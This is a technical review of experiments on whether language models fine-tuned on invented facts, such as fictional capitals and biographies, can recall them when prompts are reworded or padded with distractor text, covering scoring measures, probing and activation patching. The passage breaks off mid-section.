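# How well fine-tuned language models recall learned facts when the prompt is reworded or contains distractor text

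## Teaching a model a fact and testing whether it recalls it

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers can add facts to a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. A model that has learned a fact this way can usually repeat the sentence it was trained on, but it often fails to recall the fact when the prompt uses different words.

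One way to test recall is to fine-tune a model on an invented fact, such as "The capital of Velmora is Tessrin", until it reliably continues "The capital of Velmora is" with "Tessrin", and then give it the start of a list entry, "- Capital of Velmora:". A person who had learned the fact would complete the list entry just as easily. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) ran this test on 300 invented capitals with Pythia-410M, a small open model. The model got nearly all of them right after the trained wording and none after the list entry.

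A fact here consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Velmora, capital, Tessrin). A template is a fixed wording with slots, such as "The capital of {X} is {Y}". A model recalls a fact when it produces the answer from its weights, without being given the fact in the prompt.

### What fine-tuning optimizes

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, a paper presenting a browser tool that lets non-experts examine a model's internal states. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A longer answer takes several runs, each with the previous token appended to the input. The probability of a whole answer $a$ after a context $c$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

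$$P_\theta(a \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{|a|} P_\theta(a_t \mid c, a_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $a_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$ in small steps so as to lower a loss, the negative logarithm of this probability summed over the training set $D$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(c,a)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log P_\theta(a_t \mid c, a_{<t})$$

The sum includes only contexts that occur in $D$. If the training text uses one template for every capital, then every $c$ has the form "The capital of X is", and the loss does not include the probability of "Tessrin" after "- Capital of Velmora:". Training may still raise that probability as a side effect, because the same weights produce both probabilities. Once the model gives the answer a probability near 1 in the trained context, the loss is close to zero and the updates nearly stop, even if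 the probability after the reworded prompt is still low.

Experiments differ slightly in which tokens they include in the loss. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) computes the loss on answer tokens alone, as above. Jang and colleagues computed it on every token of the training text, including the template and the Wikipedia passages they mixed in. This adds terms to the loss but no new context in which the answer appears.

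Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. This takes a lot of memory for a large model and produces a complete new set of weights for each task.

LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced, keeps the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$, it trains two matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The model then computes with $W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

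Neither method changes the loss, so the point about contexts holds for both.

### Why experiments use invented facts

Testing a model on real facts, such as the capital of France, would show very little about whether it can recall a newly taught fact when the question is reworded. A model pretrained on much of the web has already been trained on sentences that name the capital in many wordings, and a correct answer could come from any of them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that filtering the exact question out of the training data would not solve this, because similar questions, translations and ungrammatical versions could remain. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, choosing details such as birth date, birth city and university at random. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts these biographies and notes another advantage: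 no fact in the set follows from another, so a correct answer has to come from recall, not reasoning.

Invented facts still need checking, because some answers are easy to guess. O'Neill and colleagues' original model answered 4% of the test questions acceptably before training, and 91% when the prompt contained the fact. These results provide a floor and a ceiling for later scores. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) asked a strong model each question about their fictional events with and without the source document, and marked the questions it could not answer without the document. Researchers can also keep some invented facts out of training as controls. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) uses fifty facts for training and fifty as controls.

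Researchers can also teach models obscure real facts. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, took such facts from biomedical and academic databases after confirming that the models could recall no more than about 6% of them before fine-tuning.

This much control makes the experiment somewhat less realistic. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from natural text may involve mechanisms that do not appear when a model learns from lines of made-up capitals.

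### Rewording and distractor text

The simplest change to a prompt is a new template. A template is fixed wording that the experimenter uses for every fact, such as "- Capital of {X}:" or "{X}'s capital is". A held-out template is one used in testing but not in training.

A paraphrase is any different wording that asks for or states the same fact, whether or not it comes from a template. For example, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model that an invented metal, Zorvathine, melts when cooled below −10 °C, and then asked what happens to Zorvathine below that temperature. Held-out templates also produce paraphrases, but they give the experimenter more control. A template puts the same words around every subject, so an experimenter can trace a drop in the score to those words.

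Distractor text is irrelevant to the answer and is added around a request whose wording stays the same. It may be unrelated to the fact, like the 30-token passage that Jang and colleagues placed before their prompts, or it may be related or misleading. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, trained RoBERTa on sentences of the form "S was born in O" and tested it on variants that included "S was born in O, but died somewhere else". They had also trained it on where each person died, so the added words pointed towards a competing answer. RoBERTa fills in a blank instead of continuing a text, so words after the blank can affect the result as well as words before it.

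### Scoring recall

Let a test set hold $N$ facts with subjects $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, and let $\tau(x_i)$ be the prompt that template $\tau$ makes from subject $x_i$. The accuracy under one template is the share of facts for which the model's own continuation begins with the right answer:

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{continuation of } \tau(x_i) \text{ begins with } y_i\big]$$

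The bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Write $\tau_0$ for the trained template and $H$ for the set of held-out ones. The gap between them is

$$G = A(\tau_0) - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{\tau \in H} A(\tau)$$

and the accuracy under the worst template is

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{\tau \in H} A(\tau)$$

Suppose a model scores 0.99 on the trained template and 0.95, 0.55 and 0.00 on three held-out ones. The held-out mean is 0.50, the gap between the trained score and that mean is 0.49, and the worst-template accuracy is zero. The gap depends heavily on which templates the experimenter chose, and adding a few near copies of the trained wording will shrink it. Adding them won't raise the worst-template accuracy, but that figure depends on a single wording.

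Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) use a stricter measure in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They wrote ten paraphrases of each query, took the worst result for each query, and averaged those results. Their benchmark grades open-ended replies, but when the same measure is applied to facts scored as right or wrong, it gives the share recalled under every wording tested. This share can never exceed the worst-template accuracy, $A_{\text{worst}}$. If two templates each fail on a different half of the facts, $A_{\text{worst}}$ is 0.5 and the stricter measure is zero.

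*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defines consistency as behavior that stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Consistency is not a measure of accuracy, since a model that names the same wrong capital however the question is worded is perfectly consistent.

"Accuracy gap" also has other meanings in this literature. Dai and colleagues use it for accuracy on the trained facts minus accuracy on questions that combine several facts. O'Neill and colleagues use it for the difference in accuracy when the same answers are graded leniently and strictly.

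Recall can be scored by exact generation or by ranking. In exact generation, the model writes a continuation, usually by taking the most probable token at each step, and the continuation must begin with the correct answer. Ranking compares only the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of candidates. Jang and colleagues used both. In their ranking test, a fact counts as recalled if the first token of the right capital is more probable than the first token of any other capital in a pool of 2,000, so blind guessing would succeed once in 2,000 tries. Ranking is the easier test to pass. For example, a model whose most probable next token after "- Capital of Velmora:" is a line break fails at exact generation, but it may still pass the ranking test if it gives "Tessrin" a higher probability than any other capital.

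Some apparent failures of recall come from how answers are formatted and scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks under twelve templates and traced much of their sensitivity to wording to rigid answer matching and scoring by likelihood. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged the replies. A correct answer on those general benchmarks can take many forms, whereas an invented capital has only one name. Even so, *Writability and the Pathway* gives a similar warning about its own invented facts. Its question prompts do not force a short reply, so a miss under exact matching may come from how the model phrased its answer. Format cannot fully explain the failure on list entries in the experiment by Jang and colleagues, because that failure also appears under ranking.

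### Looking inside the model

A model may answer wrongly because its weights don't store the fact, or because it fails to retrieve a fact that they do store. To find out which, researchers examine the model's internal computation. These models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In a model that continues text, a layer computes the hidden state at each position using only the previous layer's states at that position and earlier ones. The last layer's state at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

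The information that determines the model's answer must therefore pass through the position just before the answer. Jang and colleagues call the hidden state at that position the context state. In "The capital of Velmora is", it is the hidden state at the word "is", and in the list entry it is the one at the colon.

Researchers can study hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to test whether a person's details could be read from the hidden states at the person's name. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. For 9% of their questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *LUMOS*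 (2026) also finds that models encode knowledge they fail to express. It finds that the gap between encoded and expressed knowledge narrows as models get larger, which matters here because many of the fine-tuning experiments use small models. Finding information in a hidden state with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

Activation patching can test whether a hidden state affects a model's output, because it changes the computation. The experimenter saves hidden states from one run, writes them over the states in another, and observes the effect on the output, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts: "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". They rerun the Colosseum prompt with one hidden state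 from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that state was sufficient to produce the change. If the output stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

For reworded prompts, the experimenter can take the context state from the run on "The capital of Velmora is", insert it into the run on "- Capital of Velmora:", and check whether the model outputs "Tessrin". Jang and colleagues repeated their swaps with random vectors of matching size to rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would have the same effect. Dai and colleagues moved a state from one layer to another within a single prompt, so they didn't need a successful run to copy from.

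### Three explanations

Allen-Zhu and Li use their probes to support the storage explanation, which holds that training on one wording spreads the answer across the words of the sentence instead of attaching it to the subject's name, so a different request can't retrieve it. Jang and colleagues defend the retrieval explanation, which holds that the weights contain the fact in usable form but the model hasn't been trained on the other kind of request. On this view, the model could have learned to handle such requests from examples about entirely different facts. O'Neill and colleagues supply part of the evidence for the data explanation, which holds that recall fails because the training text is uniform, and that a model trained on many wordings recalls facts in new ones, whatever the mechanism inside.

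## How much recall falls when only the wording changes

Some rewordings barely reduce a model's recall of learned facts, while others reduce it to zero, and two such rewordings can differ by a single word. An explanation has to account for this variation as well as the average loss.

### Birthplaces in RoBERTa

Heinzerling and Inui ran the first controlled test in 2020 to find out whether a language model could serve as a database. A database stores facts more compactly and without errors, so the main advantage of a model would be that people could question it in their own words.

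They distinguished three possible outcomes. In rote memorization, the model learns little more than the sentence itself, and even a small rewording that keeps the meaning prevents it from answering. In generic association, it links two names but ignores the relation between them, so it might answer "Hawaii" to any question about Barack Obama. In fact memorization, it forms some abstraction of the subject and the relation, so it can answer many wordings of the prompt.

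The researchers took 100,000 birthplaces from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote each one as "S was born in O". They chose birthplaces because the answers vary so much. With a relation such as "is an instance of", a model could score well by answering "human" whenever the subject looked like a person's name. They also added 100,000 control sentences about the same people, of the form "S died in O", to detect whether a model had only linked each person with a place. Such a model would name the same place for both and get at most half of the 200,000 sentences right. RoBERTa-base memorized 98% of them, so it was using the relation, at least in the trained wordings.

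They then asked for all 100,000 birthplaces in other wordings, without any further training:

| Query | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "S was born in O" (trained) | 98% |
| The same with an ellipsis | 95% |
| The same with an exclamation mark | 90% |
| "S, who is from O" | 35% |
| A question | 32% |
| "S is from O" | 20% |
| Variants with parentheses, or with added words about the person's death | 3–13% |

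Answer format can't explain these drops in recall, because the model produced a vector rather than text. The experimenters took the entity with the nearest vector in a large table as its answer. Limited capacity is also an unlikely cause, because they found that a model of this size could memorize a million facts with 95% accuracy.

A few of the variants are not perfect paraphrases. People often say they are from a town other than the one they were born in, so a model might reasonably treat "S is from O" as a different question. But this doesn't explain the results for the variants with parentheses, such as "S (b. 1970, O)", which is a normal way to give a birthplace in a reference work. The people are also real, so RoBERTa may have read about some of them in pretraining. If that affected the scores, it made them too high.

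None of the three outcomes fits the whole table. Rote memorization can't explain why the model still recalled 90% of the facts with an exclamation mark in the prompt, and a model that had fully separated the fact from its wording would not have failed to recall four fifths of them when the prompt was "S is from O". Heinzerling and Inui concluded that the model had gone beyond both rote memorization and generic association, and on their poster for the paper they called the ability to handle paraphrased queries "brittle". The accuracies don't show what the model answered when it was wrong. It may have given the place of death, in which case generic association would still partly explain its answers to unfamiliar wordings.

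They also asked whether similarity to the trained wording predicts recall. For each template, they had the model encode all 100,000 statements, averaged the results into one vector, and measured its distance from the vector for the trained wording, "S was born in O". The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.68, so distance accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy between templates (r² = 0.46). Each template supplies only one data point, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the model clearly tended to recall fewer facts when its encoding of a query was further from that of the trained statement.

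A little training on the new wording restored most of the lost recall. After the model had memorized the original statements, the experimenters fine-tuned it on a small number of facts in the target wording and tested it again. For wordings close to the original, 5 to 50 examples were enough for good recall. The least similar wordings needed up to 500 examples to reach 90% accuracy. Since 500 examples cover only 0.5% of the birthplaces, they can't have taught the model the other 99,500. Most of the facts it had failed to produce must already have been in its weights, in some form that brief training could make available.

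This generalization across wordings depended on pretraining. A RoBERTa model with randomly initialized weights still handled the most similar wordings, but it needed more examples for less similar ones. For the least similar, its accuracy was between 1% and 4% even after 500 examples. A model trained only on the birthplace sentences can't learn that "born in" and "is from" have related meanings.

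### One trained template and seven held-out ones

RoBERTa fills in blanks, while most current language models write from left to right. Jang and colleagues used invented capitals to measure how much recall drops in left-to-right models when the wording changes. Their main experiment compares a model that had practiced other formats on earlier facts with one that saw every fact only as a statement. The second model's results show the effect of plain fine-tuning on one wording.

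This statement-only model was a Pythia-410M. They trained it on 1,000 invented capitals and then on 1,000 more, all in the form "The capital of X is Y." They scattered the sentences through Wikipedia text, about seven sentences apart, so that the model met each of the later facts about eleven times. Then they tested 300 of those later facts in eight templates. The figures are exact-generation accuracies, averaged over eight training runs:

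| Template | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" (trained) | 0.995 |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 0.987 |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 0.895 |
| "The capital city of X is" | 0.885 |
| "X's capital is" | 0.039 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 |
| "X capital:" | 0.000 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 |

The mean over the seven held-out templates is

$$\frac{0.987 + 0.895 + 0.885 + 0.039 + 0.024 + 0 + 0}{7} = 0.404$$

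The gap $G$ is therefore 0.995 − 0.404 = 0.591, and the worst-template accuracy $A_{\text{worst}}$ is zero.

None of the held-out templates scores near the mean of 0.40. Three score above 0.88 and the other four score below 0.04. An experimenter who happened to test only the three high-scoring templates would report a mean of 0.92 and a gap of 0.07, and would conclude that the model had learned the facts well. Testing only the other four would give a mean of 0.02 and a gap of 0.98 for the same model.

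The model recalled 90% of the capitals when prompted with "The city that is the capital of X is" but 4% with "X's capital is", even though the second prompt is a simpler, ordinary English phrase. Unfamiliar formats therefore don't seem to explain all four failures, although the other three failing templates end in a colon and look like entries in a form.

### The last words before the answer

The templates that work all end in "of X is", like the trained template, "The capital of X is". Jang and colleagues tested this pattern with sixteen templates, which they fixed before scoring any of them. For each one, they counted how many words just before the answer match the end of the trained template, with the subject counted as one word. "The capital city of X is" shares three words, "of X is", while "X's capital is" shares only "is".

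| Final words shared | Templates and accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "- Capital of X:" 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 1 | "X's capital is" 0.039; "For X, the capital is" 0.022; "X's capital city is" 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 2 | "The capital in X is" 0.891; "The capital city for X is" 0.546; "The seat of government for X is" 0.164; "The chief city in X is" 0.085 | 0.42 |
| 3 | "- Capital of X is" 0.948; "The capital city of X is" 0.885; "The seat of government of X is" 0.359; "The main city of X is" 0.187 | 0.59 |
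| 4 | "Indeed, the capital of X is" 0.995; "So the capital of X is" 0.992; "I know that the capital of X is" 0.987; "The city that is the capital of X is" 0.895 | 0.97 |

Recall rises with every additional shared word. The model recalled none of the capitals with "- Capital of X:" but 95% with "- Capital of X is", which differs only in its ending. Changing "The capital of X is" to "The capital of X:" lowered recall from 99.5% to 2.4%. The opening of the prompt had little influence. Recall was almost perfect after "Indeed," and "I know that", and adding an unrelated passage before the request did not change which templates worked.

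The training loss gives a partial reason for this, since no training sentence had an answer after a colon.

Recall also depends on which words are shared. Scores vary widely among templates with two or three shared words, and those that keep the word "capital" do much better than those that replace it. Among templates that keep it, the means for one to four shared words are 0.02, 0.72, 0.92 and 0.97. Some replacements also change the question slightly. A country's main city need not be its capital, so a low score for "The main city of X is" is only partly a failure to recognize a paraphrase. "The seat of government of X is" is a fairer test, and the model recalled 36% of the capitals with it.

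Word order may also explain some of the pattern. In all three templates that share one word, the country comes before any mention of a capital, while in all those that share two or more, it comes after. A left-to-right model reading "X's capital is" processes the country's name before it reaches the word "capital". The jump from 0.02 to 0.42 could come from this difference as easily as from the additional shared word, and the sixteen templates can't separate the two. Order can't be the whole explanation, though, because "- Capital of X:" uses the same order as in training and fails completely.

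The effect of the last word is not peculiar to capitals. Jang and colleagues also trained one model on five relations at once and tested each with a list entry, ending first in a colon and then in "is":

| Relation | List entry ending in a colon | List entry ending in "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.002 | 0.814 |
| Currency | 0.004 | 0.730 |
| Population | 0.038 | 0.960 |
| Founder of an organization | 0.001 | 0.862 |
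| Birth year | 0.344 | 0.987 |

Recall after a colon is better for birth years than for the other four relations, where it is close to zero. Jang and colleagues observe that year answers come more readily after a colon.

The results for RoBERTa don't follow the same rule. "S was born in O, but died somewhere else" keeps every word before the blank but was still among the worst variants. The misleading words come after the blank, where a left-to-right model would not have read them before answering. Both experiments show that recall depends on how closely the query matches the trained sentence, and for left-to-right models the match near the answer matters most.

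Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, studied a model designed to depend on the final words of its input. It uses the last two and three tokens to look up entries in a large memory table, and adds what it finds to its hidden states. To teach it a fact about a user, Li changed only the table entries that belong to one wording, such as "My favorite spice is". Li tested four facts in four other wordings each, and the model ranked the right answer first in 6 of the 16 cases. (Li gives the success rate as 50%, but that figure also counts the four wordings used to write the facts into the table.) The model also recalled a fact written under "My doctor's name is Dr." after "My GP is Dr.", which ends in the same tokens. After "I love the spice", the right spice ranked 1,400th.

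Shared endings don't explain two of the six successes. Both concern a company's office hours and share only the word "at" with the ending of the written version, so the table lookup should not have found the fact. An opening time may be easy to guess. When Li wrote each fact under all five wordings, the model answered correctly every time, but this left no unseen wording to test. The lookup table in Li's model necessarily makes recall depend on the last few words of the prompt. Pythia has no such table, but its recall still depended on the last few words after ordinary fine-tuning.

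### Other models and LoRA

Pythia-410M is very small by current standards, so Jang and colleagues repeated the statement-only training with three larger models, and once with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the trained wording was at least 0.97 each time.

| Model | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" | "- Capital of X is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.948 |
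| Pythia-410M with LoRA | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.708 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.995 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.040 | 0.266 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.603 | 0.482 | 0.998 |

In every row, recall is much better when the list entry ends in "is". The colon templates fail as badly with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. Even when the entry ends in "is", the LoRA model misses about a quarter of the capitals that the fully fine-tuned model recalls. The LoRA run also used a higher learning rate and twice as many updates, so LoRA itself may not be the cause of this additional loss.

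Qwen2.5-1.5B stands out for recalling 60% of the capitals after a list entry that wasn't in its fine-tuning data, while Pythia-1.4B, which is almost the same size, recalled 4%. Size can't explain that difference, so pretraining is the likelier cause, and Jang and colleagues accept that the effect depends on what a model has already learned about a format. Size may still help a little, since the larger Pythia does better than the smaller one on both colon templates. Jang and colleagues expect that larger models and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, could change the results further. These experiments don't show how a current frontier model would do after the same training.

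The answers are also very short. In the main experiments, each capital begins with a token that no other capital shares, so little remains once the model gets the first token right. To check this, Jang and colleagues invented two-token capitals whose first tokens overlap, and recall after the list entry was still only 0.001. They did not test sentence-long answers, such as what happens to Zorvathine when it cools. These can be worded correctly in many ways, and the scores for capitals may be a poor guide to them.

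### More facts in the same model

The loss from rewording also depends on how many facts a model has to learn. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, taught a 32-billion-parameter model between 512 and 28,672 invented facts. Each fact paired a random name with a digit from 0 to 9. They used LoRA with a rank of 16 and trained each fact in two templates. They then tested direct queries, paraphrases, and queries that reworded the relation. They report error rates, which correspond to these accuracies:

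| Facts | Direct | Paraphrased | Relation reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.965 | 0.848 | 0.806 |
| 2,048 | 0.948 | 0.804 | 0.762 |
| 8,192 | 0.666 | 0.429 | 0.374 |
| 28,672 | 0.154 | 0.122 | 0.109 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1. Paraphrasing the queries lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points at 512 facts and by 24 at 8,192. At 28,672 facts the difference almost disappears, but only because the model recalls almost none of the facts. A small gap can therefore mean either that recall is robust or that the model recalls very little with any wording. Accuracy on direct queries shows which is the case.

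Wang and colleagues explain the overall decline by limited memory. A random digit takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits to store. If the trainable part of the model has less than that available for each fact, some errors are unavoidable, even on facts in the training data. Their tests with an 8-billion-parameter model fit this account. With 8,192 facts, accuracy on direct queries rose from 0.30 to 0.90 as they raised the LoRA rank from 4 to 64. They observed that paraphrased queries fail first, and suggest that a fact must be stored with enough fidelity to be recalled when the query changes. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it sets a limit on recall in general and does not distinguish one wording from another.

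With 512 facts, this model recalled far more after a paraphrase than Pythia-410M did on average over its seven held-out templates. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the larger model saw two templates per fact and had only ten possible answers. Random digits are also harder to store than most real knowledge, in which one fact often helps predict another. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, each underlying digit determined the answers to ten queries. With 28,672 queries, the error rate was 0.563, compared with 0.866 when every query had an independent answer.

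## The view that the fact was stored in a form that cannot be queried

According to the storage explanation, uniform training text leads a model to tie an answer to the surrounding words instead of to the subject. On this view, training the model to answer questions afterwards does not help, because the weights contain no direct link from the subject to the answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li have the best evidence for this explanation. They trained their models from scratch, so they knew every sentence the models had processed.

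### A hundred thousand biographies

Each fictional person has six details: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the city where the employer is based. A program wrote one biography per person, with one sentence for each detail, always in that order. It chose the wording of each sentence from about fifty options and used the full name only in the first sentence. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". The remaining sentences call her "she" and give her birth city (Princeton), university (MIT), major (Communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and the employer's city (Menlo Park).

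Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on these biographies for 540 passes. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all six details for half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" Finally, they asked the same questions about the other half and counted only exact answers as correct. The model had therefore been trained on the biography of everyone in the test, and on the question format with 50,000 other people.

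Given the preceding text of a biography, the model predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it answered questions about the people in the fine-tuning set almost perfectly, but its best accuracy on the people in the test set was 9.7%. Much of that came from birth dates, which always appear directly after the name. The model got 33% of them right. Guessing also contributed a little, since a model that always answered "New York" would get 13.7% of the employers' cities right.

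A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes over the data. Forgetting is probably not the cause, because LoRA leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and improved the results only slightly.

### Where the employer becomes readable

Allen-Zhu and Li probed the model's last layer to find out how it had stored the details. They fed it a biography and took the hidden states at six positions, each just before one of the details. At each position, they trained a linear classifier to predict the first token of each of the six details, including those later in the text. If the model had linked Anya directly to Meta Platforms, the classifier should be able to identify her employer soon after her name.

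With one biography per person, accuracy on the employer stayed at about 2% through the first four sentences, close to the 1.5% from always guessing the most common token. It jumped to 99.5% at the position just before the employer. The employer's city became readable one sentence early, with accuracy rising from 13% to 69% at the position just before the employer's name. The employer determines the city, so the model seems to have reached the city through the employer.

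Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the model was using the wrong clues. It might infer that someone born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works for Meta, without using her name at all. A little arithmetic shows how well such a rule would work. The program drew birth dates from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, and universities from a list of 300, so the number of possible combinations is

$$200 \times 12 \times 28 \times 300 = 20{,}160{,}000$$

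The expected number of other people who share both Anya's birth date and her university is

$$\frac{99{,}999}{20{,}160{,}000} \approx 0.005$$

Birth date and university together identify about 995 of every 1,000 people, and therefore their employers. A model that had learned only to predict the employer from these two facts would get almost every employer in the training text right, and its loss on employers would be close to zero. But the question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains neither a birth date nor a university, so the model could not use this rule to answer it.

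The name identifies each person even better than this combination does, and the loss does not favor one clue over the other. Another set of biographies provides evidence that the model does rely on earlier details. In these biographies, the birth date always came before the birth city and the university always came before the major, while the order of the pairs varied. The probe's accuracy on a birth city or a major depended heavily on whether the model had already processed the other detail in the pair.

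The model still stores the information, since it can name Anya's employer by writing out her biography from the beginning. But it cannot recall the employer directly from her name.

### Changing only the biographies

If the model relies on whatever regularly comes before a detail, varying that text should force it to use the name. Allen-Zhu and Li changed the biographies and kept the model and the training settings the same:

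| Biographies for each person | Accuracy on questions | Employer readable before the first detail |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% | 2% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% | 21% |
| Five, with different wordings in the fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Five, with the same sentences in random orders | 70% | 97% |
| Five, with different wordings in random orders | 96.6% | 99.9% |

Shuffling helps because it sometimes puts the employer first, where the name is the only clue. This happens in one biography out of six, so the chance of it happening at least once in five shuffles is $1-(5/6)^5$, or about 60%. Even when the employer comes later, different details precede it each time, so no single shortcut works for all five versions.

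Rewording alone keeps the birth date and the university before the employer, so the shortcut still works and the probe can barely recover the employer at the start. The gain to 41% must come mainly from other details, such as the birth city, where the probe's accuracy rose from 6% to 45%.

A single shuffle made recall slightly worse. In the fixed order, everyone's birth date comes directly after their name, but a random order puts it there for only one person in six. The probe's accuracy on the birth month at the first position fell from 100% to 26%, which probably explains the drop in recall.

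Repeating the full name in every sentence also helped the model link the details to the name. With one biography per person, the probe's accuracy on the employer in the early sentences rose from about 2% to just over 50%. With five rewordings in the fixed order, full names raised it from 5.5% to 98% at the first position. Shuffling the sentences is therefore unnecessary for linking the employer to the name when the wording varies and every sentence includes the full name.

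In a second kind of probe, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only a person's full name and trained a linear classifier to predict the six details from the final hidden state. Its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions across the different sets of biographies. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both tests involve training something to get from names to details for some people and then testing it on others. A linear probe could also miss a detail that the model encodes in a more complicated way. Allen-Zhu and Li did try a more flexible version of the position probe, which also adjusted the model's attention weights slightly, and saw no significant improvement.

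The timing of the questions also matters. In mixed training, the model trained on the biographies of all 100,000 people and, at the same time, on questions about half of them. It then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography in the fixed order. Questions supplied 80% of the training tokens. The model first learned the answers for the people whose questions it saw, then used those answers to memorize their biographies, and only later could answer questions about the other half.

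Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the questions made the model store details under people's names from the start, and they compare this to a student preparing for a test with past exams. But the biographies were the same ones that had led to 9.7% accuracy, so the model could also have stored the same facts and learned a better way to retrieve them, as the retrieval explanation holds. Including varied biographies of other people also improved recall for people with only one biography, which fits both explanations.

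### Words that occur together

The birthday shortcut requires a text with several details. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, propose a version of the storage explanation that also applies to single sentences. From "The capital city of France is Paris", a model can learn that "Paris" tends to appear near "France" and "capital" without learning that Paris is the capital. They call the first kind of knowledge, a statistic about words, "co-occurrence", and they call knowledge of the relation itself "factual association".

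The test used 20 invented countries, each with a capital that is famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lions. One version of the text, the narrative text, stated each fact directly in ten wordings. The other, the referencing text, never put the answer next to the question. To teach that Paris is the capital of France, such a passage would assign a color to each of London, Paris and Rome, then mention only the color of France's capital. All three cities appear in the passage equally often, so co-occurrence with France can't single out Paris.

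After fine-tuning Llama 3 and Gemma models on one text or the other, they measured two ratios:

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{P(\text{another city} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}$$

$$\text{negation ratio} = \frac{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

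A model that has learned the relation should give high values for both ratios. The 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on narrative text had a log comparison ratio of 13.6, so it gave the right city a much higher probability than the wrong ones. Its log negation ratio was only 0.003, so "Copperton" had almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is". When the model was trained on the referencing text, the log ratios were 2.1 and 3.4. It favored the right capital much less strongly, but gave it a lower probability after "is not".

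Larger differences appeared when the models had to use the facts. These are the accuracies of the same Llama model, with five examples in each prompt:

| Task | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect question, such as which of two cities' animals is faster | 65.0% | 84.0% |
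| Question that combines two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

To locate the two kinds of knowledge, the researchers reset the weights layer by layer to their values before fine-tuning and checked which scores fell. In models trained on narrative text, scores on simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. After training on referencing text, they depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. Multiple-choice scores depended on the lowest third for both kinds of text.

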